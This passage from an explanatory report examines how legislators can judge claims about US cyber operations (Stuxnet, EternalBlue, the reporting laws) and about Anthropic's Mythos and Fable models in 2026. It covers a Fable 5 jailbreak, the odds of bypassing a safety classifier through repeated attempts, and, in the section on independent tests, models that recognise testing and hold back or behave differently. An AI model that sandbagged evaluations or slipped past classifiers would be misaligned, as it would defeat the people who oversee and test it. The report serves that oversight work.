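| The code will reach its target | How recently, and how fully, the agency has seen inside the target network | Signals or other intelligence from the target |
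| It will do the intended damage | Trials on copies of the target's equipment | Physical evidence, though its cause may be disputed |
| It will do no harm elsewhere | The limits written into the code, and tests on other machines | Reports of infection or damage elsewhere |
| Nobody else will reuse it | How well the agency guards its tools | Reuse disproves the prediction, but its absence so far proves little |

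### How Stuxnet chose its target

Stuxnet was a self-copying program that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. Two years later David Sanger of *The New York Times* reported that the United States and Israel had built it, and that Presidents Bush and Obama had authorised its use. Neither government has acknowledged this.

Sanger relied on unnamed officials. The security specialist Dale Peterson (*Stuxnet analysis*) had called Sanger's newspaper article "a historical fiction", but decided this was a bit harsh after reading the relevant parts of Sanger's book, *Confront and Conceal*. Sanger had interviewed people who were in the room with Obama at key meetings, though Peterson thought they had probably shaded the truth to make some people look good and others bad.

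The code spread from computer to computer, but its destructive part was supposed to run only after finding one manufacturer's industrial control equipment, and then motors of the right kind running at the speeds that centrifuges use. If it found them, it changed the speeds enough to damage the centrifuges while the operators saw normal readings.

According to Sanger, the Americans had tried the code on centrifuges of the same type, obtained from Libya, and officials had spread the wreckage of one on a table in the Situation Room for Bush to see. Any politician could have understood that test. It was good evidence that the code could break a centrifuge, but it did not show whether the code would stay in Natanz.

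### The escape and the damage

In an interview carried by Connecticut Public (2012), Sanger said the code started inside Natanz and "escaped like a zoo animal". It had come to treat the whole internet as if it were the plant, he said, "and it began propagating itself". His newspaper had at first assumed that intelligence officials released the code on the internet, hoping it would find its way into Iran's nuclear facilities.

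According to Sanger in WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), American and Israeli officials then met Obama in the Situation Room, and he asked whether the code could damage computers outside the plant. They assured him that it could not, and he let the programme continue.

The assurance seems to have been roughly right. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by September 2010, around 60 per cent of them in Iran, but there are no well-documented cases of Stuxnet wrecking machinery anywhere else. Roll Call's *House demands to see Trump's cyberwarfare directive* (2019) says Stuxnet "later affected other industrial systems around the world", which is true in that it infected them and their owners had to remove it.

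The limits on damage held, but the limits on spreading failed. A member told only that the operation was "contained" could not have known whether the briefer meant the damage or the spread. An engineer with the code could have checked both, at least in part. Outside researchers without clearance later worked out the target from the code alone, although it took them months.

Sanger reports that within a week of the meeting, a new version of the code brought down 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. But an analysis of inspectors' counts by the Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank, suggests that Iran removed about 1,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009, months before the escape became known. These may be the same losses, with one date mistaken, or two separate rounds of damage.

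Estimates of the delay differ more. Sanger said the official internal estimate was that the code had set Iran back 18 months to two years, while some outside experts believed the Iranians had recovered fairly quickly. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium kept growing through 2010.

Inspectors can count missing centrifuges, but measuring a delay requires an estimate of how fast Iran would have gone without the attack. Sanger thought nobody would ever know whether Iran would otherwise have built far better machines. A member briefed on the operation could have asked for the count and for the assumptions behind the 18-month estimate, and should have trusted the count much more.

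### What Senator Feinstein learned from a book

If the operation was a covert action, the president was required to notify at least the Gang of Eight. No official account of a briefing is public. The best-known evidence is a remark by Senator Feinstein, who belonged to the group as chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee.

In June 2012, Senator Dianne Feinstein was partway through David Sanger's *Confront and Conceal* when she told the *San Francisco Chronicle*, "You learn more from the book than I did as chairman of the intelligence ..." emptywheel's *DiFi Admits She Okayed Unleashing 21st Century WMD with Inadequate Details* quotes the remark, and KQED's *David Sanger's 'Confront and Conceal'* (2012) paraphrases it.

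emptywheel took this to mean that she had approved Stuxnet without knowing important details. That is plausible, but the quoted words do not mention Stuxnet, and the book covers several secret programmes. She did not say what she had learned.

She meant to complain about leaks. PBS's *Congress Eyes Crackdown Over Leaks About Secret Programs* shows her saying "This has to stop" alongside the committee's senior Republican, Saxby Chambliss, who thought the disclosures had endangered lives. The remark is fairly credible because it made her look poorly informed and didn't help her case against the leakers. It suggests that officials told her less than they told a journalist, for reasons unrelated to her technical training.

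### EternalBlue and the price of a secret flaw

An operation like Stuxnet depends on vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software, and on exploits, which are methods of using those flaws to break in. An exploit generally stays useful only while the software's maker does not know about the flaw. An agency that finds a flaw therefore has to choose between keeping it secret and reporting it so that the maker can fix it for everyone.

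EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Microsoft Windows that shares files between computers. Former officials told *The Washington Post* in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years and gathered a great deal of intelligence with it.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. Microsoft patched the flaw used by one of them, EternalBlue, in March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, and the group published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked the files on infected computers and demanded payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. The US government blamed North Korea.

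The public does not know whether any legislator had heard of EternalBlue before the leak. If an official had told a legislator in 2012 that keeping the flaw secret was worth the risk, the legislator would have needed to know how valuable the intelligence was, how likely the NSA was to lose the exploit, and how much harm that loss would cause in order to test the claim.

The harm was very hard to estimate in advance. Cyence, a firm that models cyber risk, put WannaCry's possible cost at $4 billion. Even with that figure in 2012, the member would still have needed to know how likely a leak was, and nobody had a sound basis for choosing between a 1 per cent and a 5 per cent chance each year. Over five years, the expected cost is about $200 million at the lower rate and about $900 million at the higher one.

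An engineer could have warned that a leak might be extremely damaging, because the flaw existed on a very large number of computers and let an attacker spread from one machine to the next without anyone opening a file. But no engineer could have predicted the theft, or that so many organisations would still not have installed the repair two months later. The odds of somebody else finding a flaw also change over time, and AI models that search for vulnerabilities have probably raised them.

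Intelligence committee members had one good opportunity, after the Shadow Brokers started publishing in August 2016, to ask plainly what else the thieves might hold and whether the NSA had warned the companies concerned.

### What the cyber reporting laws require

Since 2013 Congress has built separate reporting rules for military cyber operations. The reports go to the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers, so more members are entitled to hear about these operations than about a restricted covert action.

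The oldest rule, section 484 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, requires quarterly briefings. Officials from the Pentagon, Cyber Command (the military's cyber force) and the Joint Chiefs of Staff must describe all offensive operations and significant defensive ones from the previous quarter, along with legal issues, new presidential directives, and the problems that major adversaries pose. Members get an unclassified memorandum and a summary sheet called a "classified placemat". A related provision of the Code confirms that the briefings also cover clandestine operations.

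A second rule, which Congress passed in 2017 and tightened in 2021, covers sensitive operations. Section 395 of the U.S. Code requires the defence secretary to notify the committees in writing within 48 hours after one takes place. It covers operations against terrorist groups, and against countries with which US forces are not openly fighting. An operation counts as sensitive if it rates medium or high on any of these:

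- estimated collateral effects, meaning unintended harm to other systems
- intelligence gained or lost
- the probability of political retaliation
- the probability of detection, when the operation is supposed to stay hidden
- the collateral effects that result

The secretary may add other operations. Covert action is exempt, since it has its own notice rules.

Most of these ratings are predictions by the department that carries out the operation. If planners wrongly rate the chance of detection as low, and nothing else on the list applies, the law does not require a notice even after the target has found the code. The list appears to cover what actually happened, as well as what planners expected, only for collateral effects. The section does not define low, medium or high.

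*The Bloody Nose* (Ali, 2019) identified another limit, arguing that the 48-hour rule would not change the oversight of certain preparatory operations, in which forces enter a network ahead of a conventional attack. Ali was writing before the 2021 changes, but the problem he described is real. In June 2019 *The New York Times* reported that American operators had placed damaging code in Russia's energy sector for possible later use. According to Roll Call, the Pentagon called the report inaccurate but did not elaborate. If such code exists, it has already reached its target, but predictions about the damage it would do, there and elsewhere, remain untested until it is used.

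Under a third rule, in section 396, the committees are notified within 48 hours of a cyber weapon's use, and every quarter they receive the combined results of legal reviews of such weapons. The reviews assess whether a weapon is lawful under international law, so an unreliable weapon can still pass.

The law requires the Pentagon to describe its cyber operations, but none of these rules requires it to hand over test results. The closest requirement is that the quarterly briefing measure the readiness of the cyber forces with "both quantitative and qualitative metrics". Those metrics cover people, training and equipment, and a well-trained team can still misjudge what its code will do.

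Congress could get better evidence without asking for any code. The Pentagon already has to make the ratings to apply the 48-hour rule. If each quarterly briefing listed the ratings for past operations beside what had happened since, a member with no technical training could see how often the ratings had been right. Suppose planners had rated 40 operations as unlikely to be detected and the targets had found ten of them. The committee would then know how much to trust the next such rating. The record would make the planners look more accurate than they were, because some targets find an intrusion and keep quiet about it, but it would still be evidence that members do not automatically receive now.

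### The struggle to see the 2018 memorandum

Members also had trouble obtaining the Pentagon's rules for approving operations. Under President Obama, a classified directive required the White House to coordinate agencies before an offensive cyber operation went ahead. Roll Call reports that his administration feared such operations could spread to friendly countries' networks, as Stuxnet had. In 2018 President Trump replaced the directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which let the defence secretary approve some operations. John Bolton, his national security adviser, said publicly that it "effectively reverses those restraints".

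The memorandum stayed secret. Nextgov's *Langevin presses Trump for details on cyber ops* (2019) reports that the Democratic and Republican leaders of the House Armed Services Committee asked Trump for a copy in February 2019. The White House did not provide one, although Roll Call's *House to Trump* (2019) notes that the members who asked were already cleared to see classified information. Jim Langevin, the Democrat who led the effort, supported a more aggressive approach to adversaries but wanted to know that the military was not using its new authority "in a Wild West fashion".

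His counterparts in the Senate were less troubled. Mike Rounds, the Republican chair of the cybersecurity subcommittee, did not feel he needed the document because he was "very comfortable with the briefings I received on it". The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Joe Manchin, answered twice that he "had some briefings".

Rounds may have been right about the memorandum's contents. But, as with the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, a member who had only heard a summary could not tell what it left out. Members need no technical training to read an approval procedure and see who has to agree before an operation starts, so this was a poor case for relying on a summary.

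Congress used the annual defence act, which Trump signed in December 2019, to demand the memorandum. MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long-Awaited Memorandum from White House on Cyber Policy* reports that members saw it early in 2020, after a wait that Langevin put at more than 17 months. He said he was now "more confident that the necessary checks are in place".

The same act required a written summary of every named military cyber operation of the previous year. Langevin still wanted "meaningful metrics for success that go beyond simply the number of operations conducted". Around the 2018 midterm elections, for example, Cyber Command temporarily shut down the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll farm" that had tried to influence the 2016 election. Members could confirm the shutdown, but they could learn little from it about whether voters saw less propaganda.

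### Developments up to 2026

The memorandum has outlasted the dispute over it. In 2022, when President Biden was considering changes to it, the two legislators who chaired a commission on cyber strategy urged him to keep it, according to WisPolitics' *Cyberspace Solarium co-chairs urge President Biden to maintain cyberdeterrence posture*. DiMolfetta reported in *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* that Trump's second administration also planned to re-examine it.

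Congress has continued to ask for documents. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* includes a subcommittee proposal from May 2026 to withhold a quarter of the travel budget of the defence secretary's office. The money would be withheld until the secretary certified that the committees had received every execute order that a 2024 law entitles them to see. Execute orders direct forces to carry out military operations, including cyber operations. They would show members what the military planned to do, but not the results.

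On 12 August 2026 Trump created a new way to run cyber operations without going through the Pentagon. His presidential memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), sets up a programme in which vetted American companies break into, spy on and disrupt the systems of foreign criminal groups. Officials from the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security must approve each operation in writing, and may not approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone.

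The 48-hour rule and the quarterly briefings cover the military, so neither applies to these companies. The memorandum requires an annual report to two White House officials, with the first due by February 2027. The public text does not mention Congress, although there is also a classified annex. The committees that oversee the two departments can still ask for information.

Members who do ask will have to judge the same predictions as before, plus one about who the target is. Under the memorandum, officials must assume that a foreign group does not belong to a government unless "clear intelligence" shows that it does. A company that discovers it has hit an American's computer by mistake must stop and notify the centre that runs the programme, which then notifies the Justice Department, but this safeguard depends on the company noticing the mistake.

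## Claims about what an AI model can do: the Mythos and Fable case of 2026

AI models can now do part of the work of a cyber operation, such as finding software flaws and writing exploits for them, so legislators also have to judge technical claims about what a particular model can do. In June 2026 they heard two such claims about models from Anthropic, an American AI company. A senator said one model had broken into most of the government's classified computer systems within hours, and the Commerce Department decided that two of the company's models were too dangerous for foreigners to use.

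The model in the senator's remark was Mythos, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic announced an early version, Mythos Preview, on 7 April, according to a timeline in *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* (The CyberSec Guru, 2026). The company gave access only to a vetted group of organisations, under a scheme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them.

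On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

### A remark at a banking hearing

On 11 June Senator Mark Warner told the Senate Banking Committee that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and Cyber Command. As vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Warner belonged to the Gang of Eight.

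The hearing was a poor place to check the claim. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, from a trade association and three research organisations, and none from the NSA. Warner was also making a separate argument, against relying on voluntary testing. Virtual Uncle's blog post *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America* quotes him at greater length, saying "thank God it was Anthropic" and warning that a less ethical company might be next.

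On 23 June an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more cautious account (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together through Project Glasswing, and it had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours. The official said this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. An intruder who has found a flaw still has to write an exploit that works on that system and then get past its other defences.

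The official said that finding the flaws quickly did not show that Mythos had broken in, but did not rule out that it had or say how many systems had flaws. This account comes from one anonymous official, who may have wanted to calm the public. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. So it is reasonably well established that Mythos quickly found flaws in some secret systems, but not that it got into any of them.

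Warner does not appear to have replied publicly to the official's correction. In a later speech (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda*), he again called for mandatory testing, but said only that advanced models can help identify vulnerabilities and automate cyber operations. He may have dropped the stronger claim because he had learned it was wrong, or because the speech was mostly about jobs, data centres and competition. Walsh (2026), in *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are*, reported that by November Warner was the incoming chairman of the Intelligence Committee and wanted a law requiring companies to disclose AI vulnerabilities.

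Warner was better prepared for this subject than most legislators because he had a career in technology before entering politics. Rudd was a general with a background in special operations. According to The CyberSec Guru, several senators, including Ron Wyden, had opposed his confirmation because he lacked direct experience of cyber operations and electronic intelligence. The claim passed from the testers to Rudd and then to Warner. The public cannot tell which of them changed "found flaws" to "broke into", so Warner could have been wrong even if he repeated Rudd's words exactly.

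He could have learned the difference by asking whether Mythos got in or only found a way in. He needed no engineering knowledge to ask that, but he would have had to suspect that the two were different.

### How the claim changed as people repeated it

*The Economist* printed Warner's remark on 14 June, in an article by Shashank Joshi about the government's restrictions on Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* recounts that about a week later people on social media were saying the NSA had confirmed a breach. Joshi wrote that "it would be a mistake to read that literally, I think", and that the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions". He regretted not adding caveats.

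Joshi's "I think" and "surely" suggest that he was making an informed guess. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* reported the other tools and special conditions as fact, and added that the conditions were "simulated". Virtual Uncle first called a test on replica networks "the credible reading", then stated as fact that the NSA had run one. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) reported that the agencies ran Mythos against their own classified environments. The official's words fit that version better, but they do not rule out a test on a copy.

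These sceptical accounts corrected a real exaggeration, but some of the reassuring details they added had no better support than the breach had.

The reported number of systems changed too. Warner's "our classified systems" could mean those of the NSA, the military or the whole government. Tom's Hardware took it to mean the NSA's. VPN Central's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Reportedly Broke Into NSA Classified Systems During Test* referred to almost all the classified systems "tested", which would be a much smaller claim if the testers had chosen only, say, five.

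The official's correction did not stop the original version from spreading either. Two days later, a Pakistani newspaper carried Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026) under a subheading that attributed the words directly to the NSA's chief. A legislator who read it could have thought Rudd had now confirmed the claim himself.

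### Which model, and when

Accounts of the test also differ on which version of Mythos the agencies used. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* names Mythos Preview, the April version, while VPN Central names Mythos 5. The Associated Press says only "Mythos".

The test is very unlikely to have taken place on 11 June, the date Tom's Hardware gives. Warner spoke at a hearing that began at 10 a.m. that day, and Rudd had already told him the result. The test took hours, and it would have had to finish early enough for the news to reach Rudd and then Warner before he spoke. Tom's Hardware probably confused the date of Warner's remark with the date of the test.

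The agencies most likely tested Mythos Preview, some time between early April and early June. It had been available to Glasswing partners for two months when Warner spoke, and Mythos 5 for only two days. In April, Axios had reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview to look for flaws in its own systems. But the NSA also had Mythos 5 at some point, possibly before the official release. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported later in June that parts of the agency had lost access to it.

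The version matters because the government restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A test of Mythos Preview gives some evidence of what the later models could probably do without safeguards, but none about whether Fable 5's safeguards worked, which was the main technical question in the dispute that followed.

### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 pm on the day after the hearing, Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department. It barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether they were in the United States or abroad. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

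Because this was an export order rather than a covert action, it needed no presidential finding, and the rules on notifying the Gang of Eight did not apply. The probable legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). That law lets the Commerce Department notify a company by "is informed" letter that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department does not publish these letters, which it has used fairly often for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

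Anthropic announced the order the same day, so its existence was never secret. But the government did not publish its evidence, and members of Congress had to judge a technical claim without seeing that evidence. In that respect their position was much like Rockefeller's in 2003, except that they could discuss the matter freely.

Officials and journalists gave several reasons for the order:

- **Military use abroad.** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) is based on a copy of the letter.
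- **A jailbreak.** A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Amazon told the government that its researchers might have found one for Fable 5, according to Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*.
- **Suspected Chinese access.** Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* relays a report that this was "partly" the reason. Officials had earlier worried about a South Korean telecoms company with access to Mythos, reportedly because they suspected it of ties to China.
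- **Anthropic's conduct.** A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5, as Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported.

These reasons are compatible. A jailbreak could give foreign intelligence services the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block, and a poor response from the company could persuade officials to issue an order instead of asking for a fix. The South Korean case explains the timing less well because, by Duncan's account, Anthropic had already withdrawn that company's access, and officials had held off on restrictions as a result.

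Tom's Hardware and Virtual Uncle suggested another reason, that the NSA's test had alarmed the government. Neither cites an official who said so, and their evidence seems to be mostly that Warner spoke the day before the order.

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. This conflict is a reason to treat both sides' accounts with some caution.

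An AI engineer advising Congress could have tested only part of the government's case. Anyone with the details and access to the model can test whether Amazon's method works. Evidence about Chinese access would have to come from intelligence, and a judgement about recklessness would depend on records of who had told whom what, and when.

### What the jailbreak unlocked

Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the jailbreak on the day of the order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It understood that the method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the flaws were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

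Anthropic gave more detail on 30 June, after reviewing Amazon's report with the government and Amazon. The first statement had left out that, in one case, Fable 5 also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The company then gave the same tasks to other models, and many weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could produce the same exploit, including its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

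If these results are right, Amazon's demonstration was not dangerous in itself, because an attacker could have done the same with unrestricted tools. The results are less informative about the jailbreak, because a method that gets Fable 5 to find easy flaws might also get it to find hard ones, and tests on easy flaws alone cannot show whether it does. To find out, testers would have to use the method on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models cannot. Anthropic said that the method had not exposed any abilities unique to Mythos, but the only comparison it described used the flaws in Amazon's report.

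The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but a committee with Amazon's report and an engineer could have checked its comparison within days by running the same tasks on several public models.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time but also rejects more harmless requests. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic does not say when the researchers reached this view. If they already held it on 12 June, the department either overruled them or did not ask them. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

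### "Not uniquely good"

Outside experts quickly sided with Anthropic. By 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, and by 23 June more than 100 had. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into working attacks, but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many said they regularly used other models for this work, including open-source ones.

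Their experience is relevant, but some worked for companies with a stake in the outcome. Nvidia, for example, was reportedly a Glasswing partner.

The signatories also warned that it was dangerous to take away the best tools for cyber defence without good reason. This is hard to reconcile with their point that other models are about as good. If that is true, an order against Mythos does little to stop attackers, but defenders can switch to other models too. The two points are more compatible if different models find different flaws, because defenders then benefit from having all of them.

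Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, and that this made it "uniquely attractive" to attackers. It defended Fable 5 by saying that the safeguards kept those abilities out of reach. A legislator who heard only that Anthropic and the experts both opposed the order could have missed that they disagreed about whether Mythos was ordinary.

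### The House letter

On 18 June four members of the House wrote to Lutnick: Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, both California Democrats; Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who develops video games; and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican. They had talked to experts before writing, something members of the Gang of Eight generally cannot do after a restricted briefing.

Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) contains 12 numbered questions. Many concern the department's legal powers and procedures. The others ask about evidence, and some of those have at least partial answers in public:

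- **What was the factual basis for the risk of military intelligence use?** Lutnick's letter named the risk, but Anthropic said that it gave no specific details.
- **Which technical evaluations and red team reports supported the decision, and who took part?** (A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.) The only report that Anthropic has linked to the order is Amazon's.
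- **Do other models have the same capability, and has the department tested them all against the same standard?** Anthropic's results suggest that other models can do what Amazon showed. They do not cover everything Mythos 5 can do, and they say nothing about what the department tested.
- **Did the developer see the evidence and have a chance to fix the problem first?** Anthropic said that it received only verbal evidence. A person close to the company told Reuters that the administration first made contact on the day of the order, whereas the official who complained of recklessness implied that Anthropic had reacted badly to earlier concerns.
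- **What would the department need to see before restoring access?** When it allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy it, according to Fortune (2026).

The members asked for a reply by 26 June and offered to attend a classified discussion if necessary. It is unclear whether the department replied.

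The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Bove's (2026) *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* reported that access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's published commitments include earlier government access to new models, faster sharing of information about jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Most of these concern future cooperation. Officials may have dropped the order because they had got what they wanted, so its end is weak evidence about whether the models were dangerous on 12 June.

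The letter's best question was about other models. If the department had tested every leading model by the same method, it could have answered with a table of results. If it had not, it had little technical basis for singling out Anthropic's models.

### What to ask about a capability claim

Claims that a model "broke in" or "bypassed the safeguards" can mean very different things depending on how the test worked. The table lists the questions a legislator would want answered, with the public answers for the test on classified systems and for Amazon's report on Fable 5.

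| Question | Mythos and the classified systems | Amazon's report on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model find flaws or exploit them? | Found them within hours; unclear whether it exploited any | Found several and wrote an exploit for one |
| Did it start inside or outside the network? | Not public | Does not apply, since it was reading code |
| Did testers supply the source code? | Not public | Yes, by Anthropic's account |
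| How much did people or other tools help? | Not public | Researchers devised the prompts |
| How many attempts did it have? | Not public | Not public |
| Could other models do the same? | Not public | Yes, by Anthropic's account |

The starting point matters because classified networks are normally cut off from the internet. If the testers ran Mythos on a computer inside the network, they had already done what an outside attacker would find hardest. The result would still show what a disloyal employee or a spy with a foothold could do, but a foreign hacker could not simply repeat it from abroad.

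Source code is the text programmers write to create a program. A model that can read it can look for mistakes directly instead of probing the running program from outside. Attackers can get the source code of open-source software, but usually not of software the government wrote for itself.

The type of software also matters. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that models such as Mythos do best on software like the code they were trained on, including major browsers and popular open-source projects. They are probably weakest on specialised software, such as industrial control systems and older embedded devices. If the classified systems ran mostly on ordinary commercial software, it is less surprising that Mythos found flaws in them quickly.

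It is hard to measure how much human help contributed to the test result. According to Tom's Hardware, the *Financial Times* reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to adapt Mythos for its operations. Nobody has said whether they took part in the test. If they did, the result shows what Mythos can do with help from some of the people who know it best, and an ordinary user might achieve much less with it.

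Anthropic has started to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. Legislators could sensibly ask about these things too. But the companies that would have to act on a high score are designing the scale, so someone else should check how they apply it.

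### Ten per cent and 88 per cent

The number of attempts can change a result more than almost anything else in the table. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of breaking into a system each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, its chance of failing 20 times in a row is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent, so its chance of succeeding at least once is about 88 per cent.

A briefer could accurately say that this model fails in nine out of ten attempts, or that it gets into nearly nine out of ten systems. Given 20 attempts at each of 50 systems, it would get into about 44 of them on average, which many people would call "almost all".

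The attempts may not be independent, though. Suppose one system in ten has a flaw that the model finds every time, and the other nine have none that it can find. The average success rate is still 10 per cent, but after 20 attempts at each system the model has got into only one in ten. Real cases probably fall in between. A member therefore needs to know how many systems the testers tried and how the results varied among them, as well as the average.

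The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. If a classifier lets through 1 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that when its new classifier misses Amazon's method, the model may reveal information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic also monitors users for misuse, so a person who tried 100 times might lose access before succeeding. A legislator who hears "over 99 per cent" should ask what happens in the remaining cases and whether anyone notices repeated attempts.

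### Independent tests and models that recognise them

The Next Web reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, judged Mythos substantially more capable at offensive cyber work than any model it had tested before. The institute's judgment is better evidence of Mythos's general ability than Warner's remark or Anthropic's publicity, because the institute did not make the model and was not trying to justify the American order.

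The institute's assessment contradicts the experts' letter less directly than it seems to. The institute compared Mythos with models it had already tested, and the experts were writing in June about the tools they used at work. Rival models may have improved in the meantime, or a large advantage in difficult tests may matter less in routine security work. The assessment also cannot show whether Mythos could get into a particular American network.

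The order also made independent evidence harder to get. Straight Arrow News reported that it stopped allied governments from using Mythos, including the institute.

Independent tests are also limited because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. This matters less when the model succeeds, because writing a working exploit shows that it can write one, whatever it believed about its surroundings. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or may be holding back. A refusal during a test is also weaker evidence of safety if the model would have agreed to the same request from a real user. So a legislator can put more trust in a briefer's claim that a model did something than in a claim that it cannot or will not do something.

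Recognising a test can also make a model more helpful. A model may be more willing to attack a network if it believes the owner has given permission than if it is working for a criminal. Success in an authorised exercise therefore shows that the model can carry out an attack, but not how it would respond to an attacker's request.

### Demonstrations behind closed doors

Some members saw Mythos at work. Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, told Punchbowl News about a closed-door demonstration, and Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after ‘closed-door demo’ of new tech* (2026) relayed his account. Anthropic told the model to "find a vulnerability in a bank and empty accounts", he said, "and then it went and did it". The bank was presumably a mock-up. The model could then find the flaw and fix it.

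The demonstration left Garbarino "scared", but he seems to have grasped from that one example the difference between a model that gives advice and one that acts, which is hard to convey in a written briefing. He said that people would be able to learn how to carry out an attack and also tell the model "to do it for you".

Garbarino also worried that someone at home could shut down a gas pipeline or raise the chlorine in a town's water supply. Pipelines and water plants run on industrial control systems, the kind of software on which Schneier on Security expected Mythos to do worst without an expert's help. Garbarino may still be right to worry, since some attackers have that expertise, but a successful attack on a bank's software is weak evidence that the same could be done to a water plant.

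His account also changed in the retelling. According to Punchbowl, "one unspecified model" took 30 seconds to produce a plan for kidnapping a lawmaker. Raw Story presented this as Anthropic's demonstration of its latest technology.

A demonstration has the same weakness as the wrecked centrifuge that officials reportedly showed President Bush. Whoever runs it chooses the target and can rehearse, and the audience does not see the failed attempts. Garbarino guessed that "95% of my colleagues don't understand what the hell's going on". Those colleagues would learn more if they chose the target from several possibilities and then asked Anthropic to give the same task to an older public model. If the older model also emptied the accounts, they would learn more about the bank's security than about Mythos's abilities.

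## Claims about computing power and imminent AI threats

The government could test Mythos because Anthropic gave it access. If officials warn legislators about a model that a rival is training in secret, neither group can test it. The officials' evidence is more likely to concern computing power, meaning how many chips the rival has and how much computing they have done.

Engineers measure the computing work used to train an AI model in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and a model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Anyone who has the inputs can check a training compute figure with a calculator.

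### Two ways to estimate training compute

One method estimates total computation from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the top speed of each, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the time they ran. Engineers call this share "utilisation". It is well below 100 per cent in large training runs because chips spend time waiting for data.

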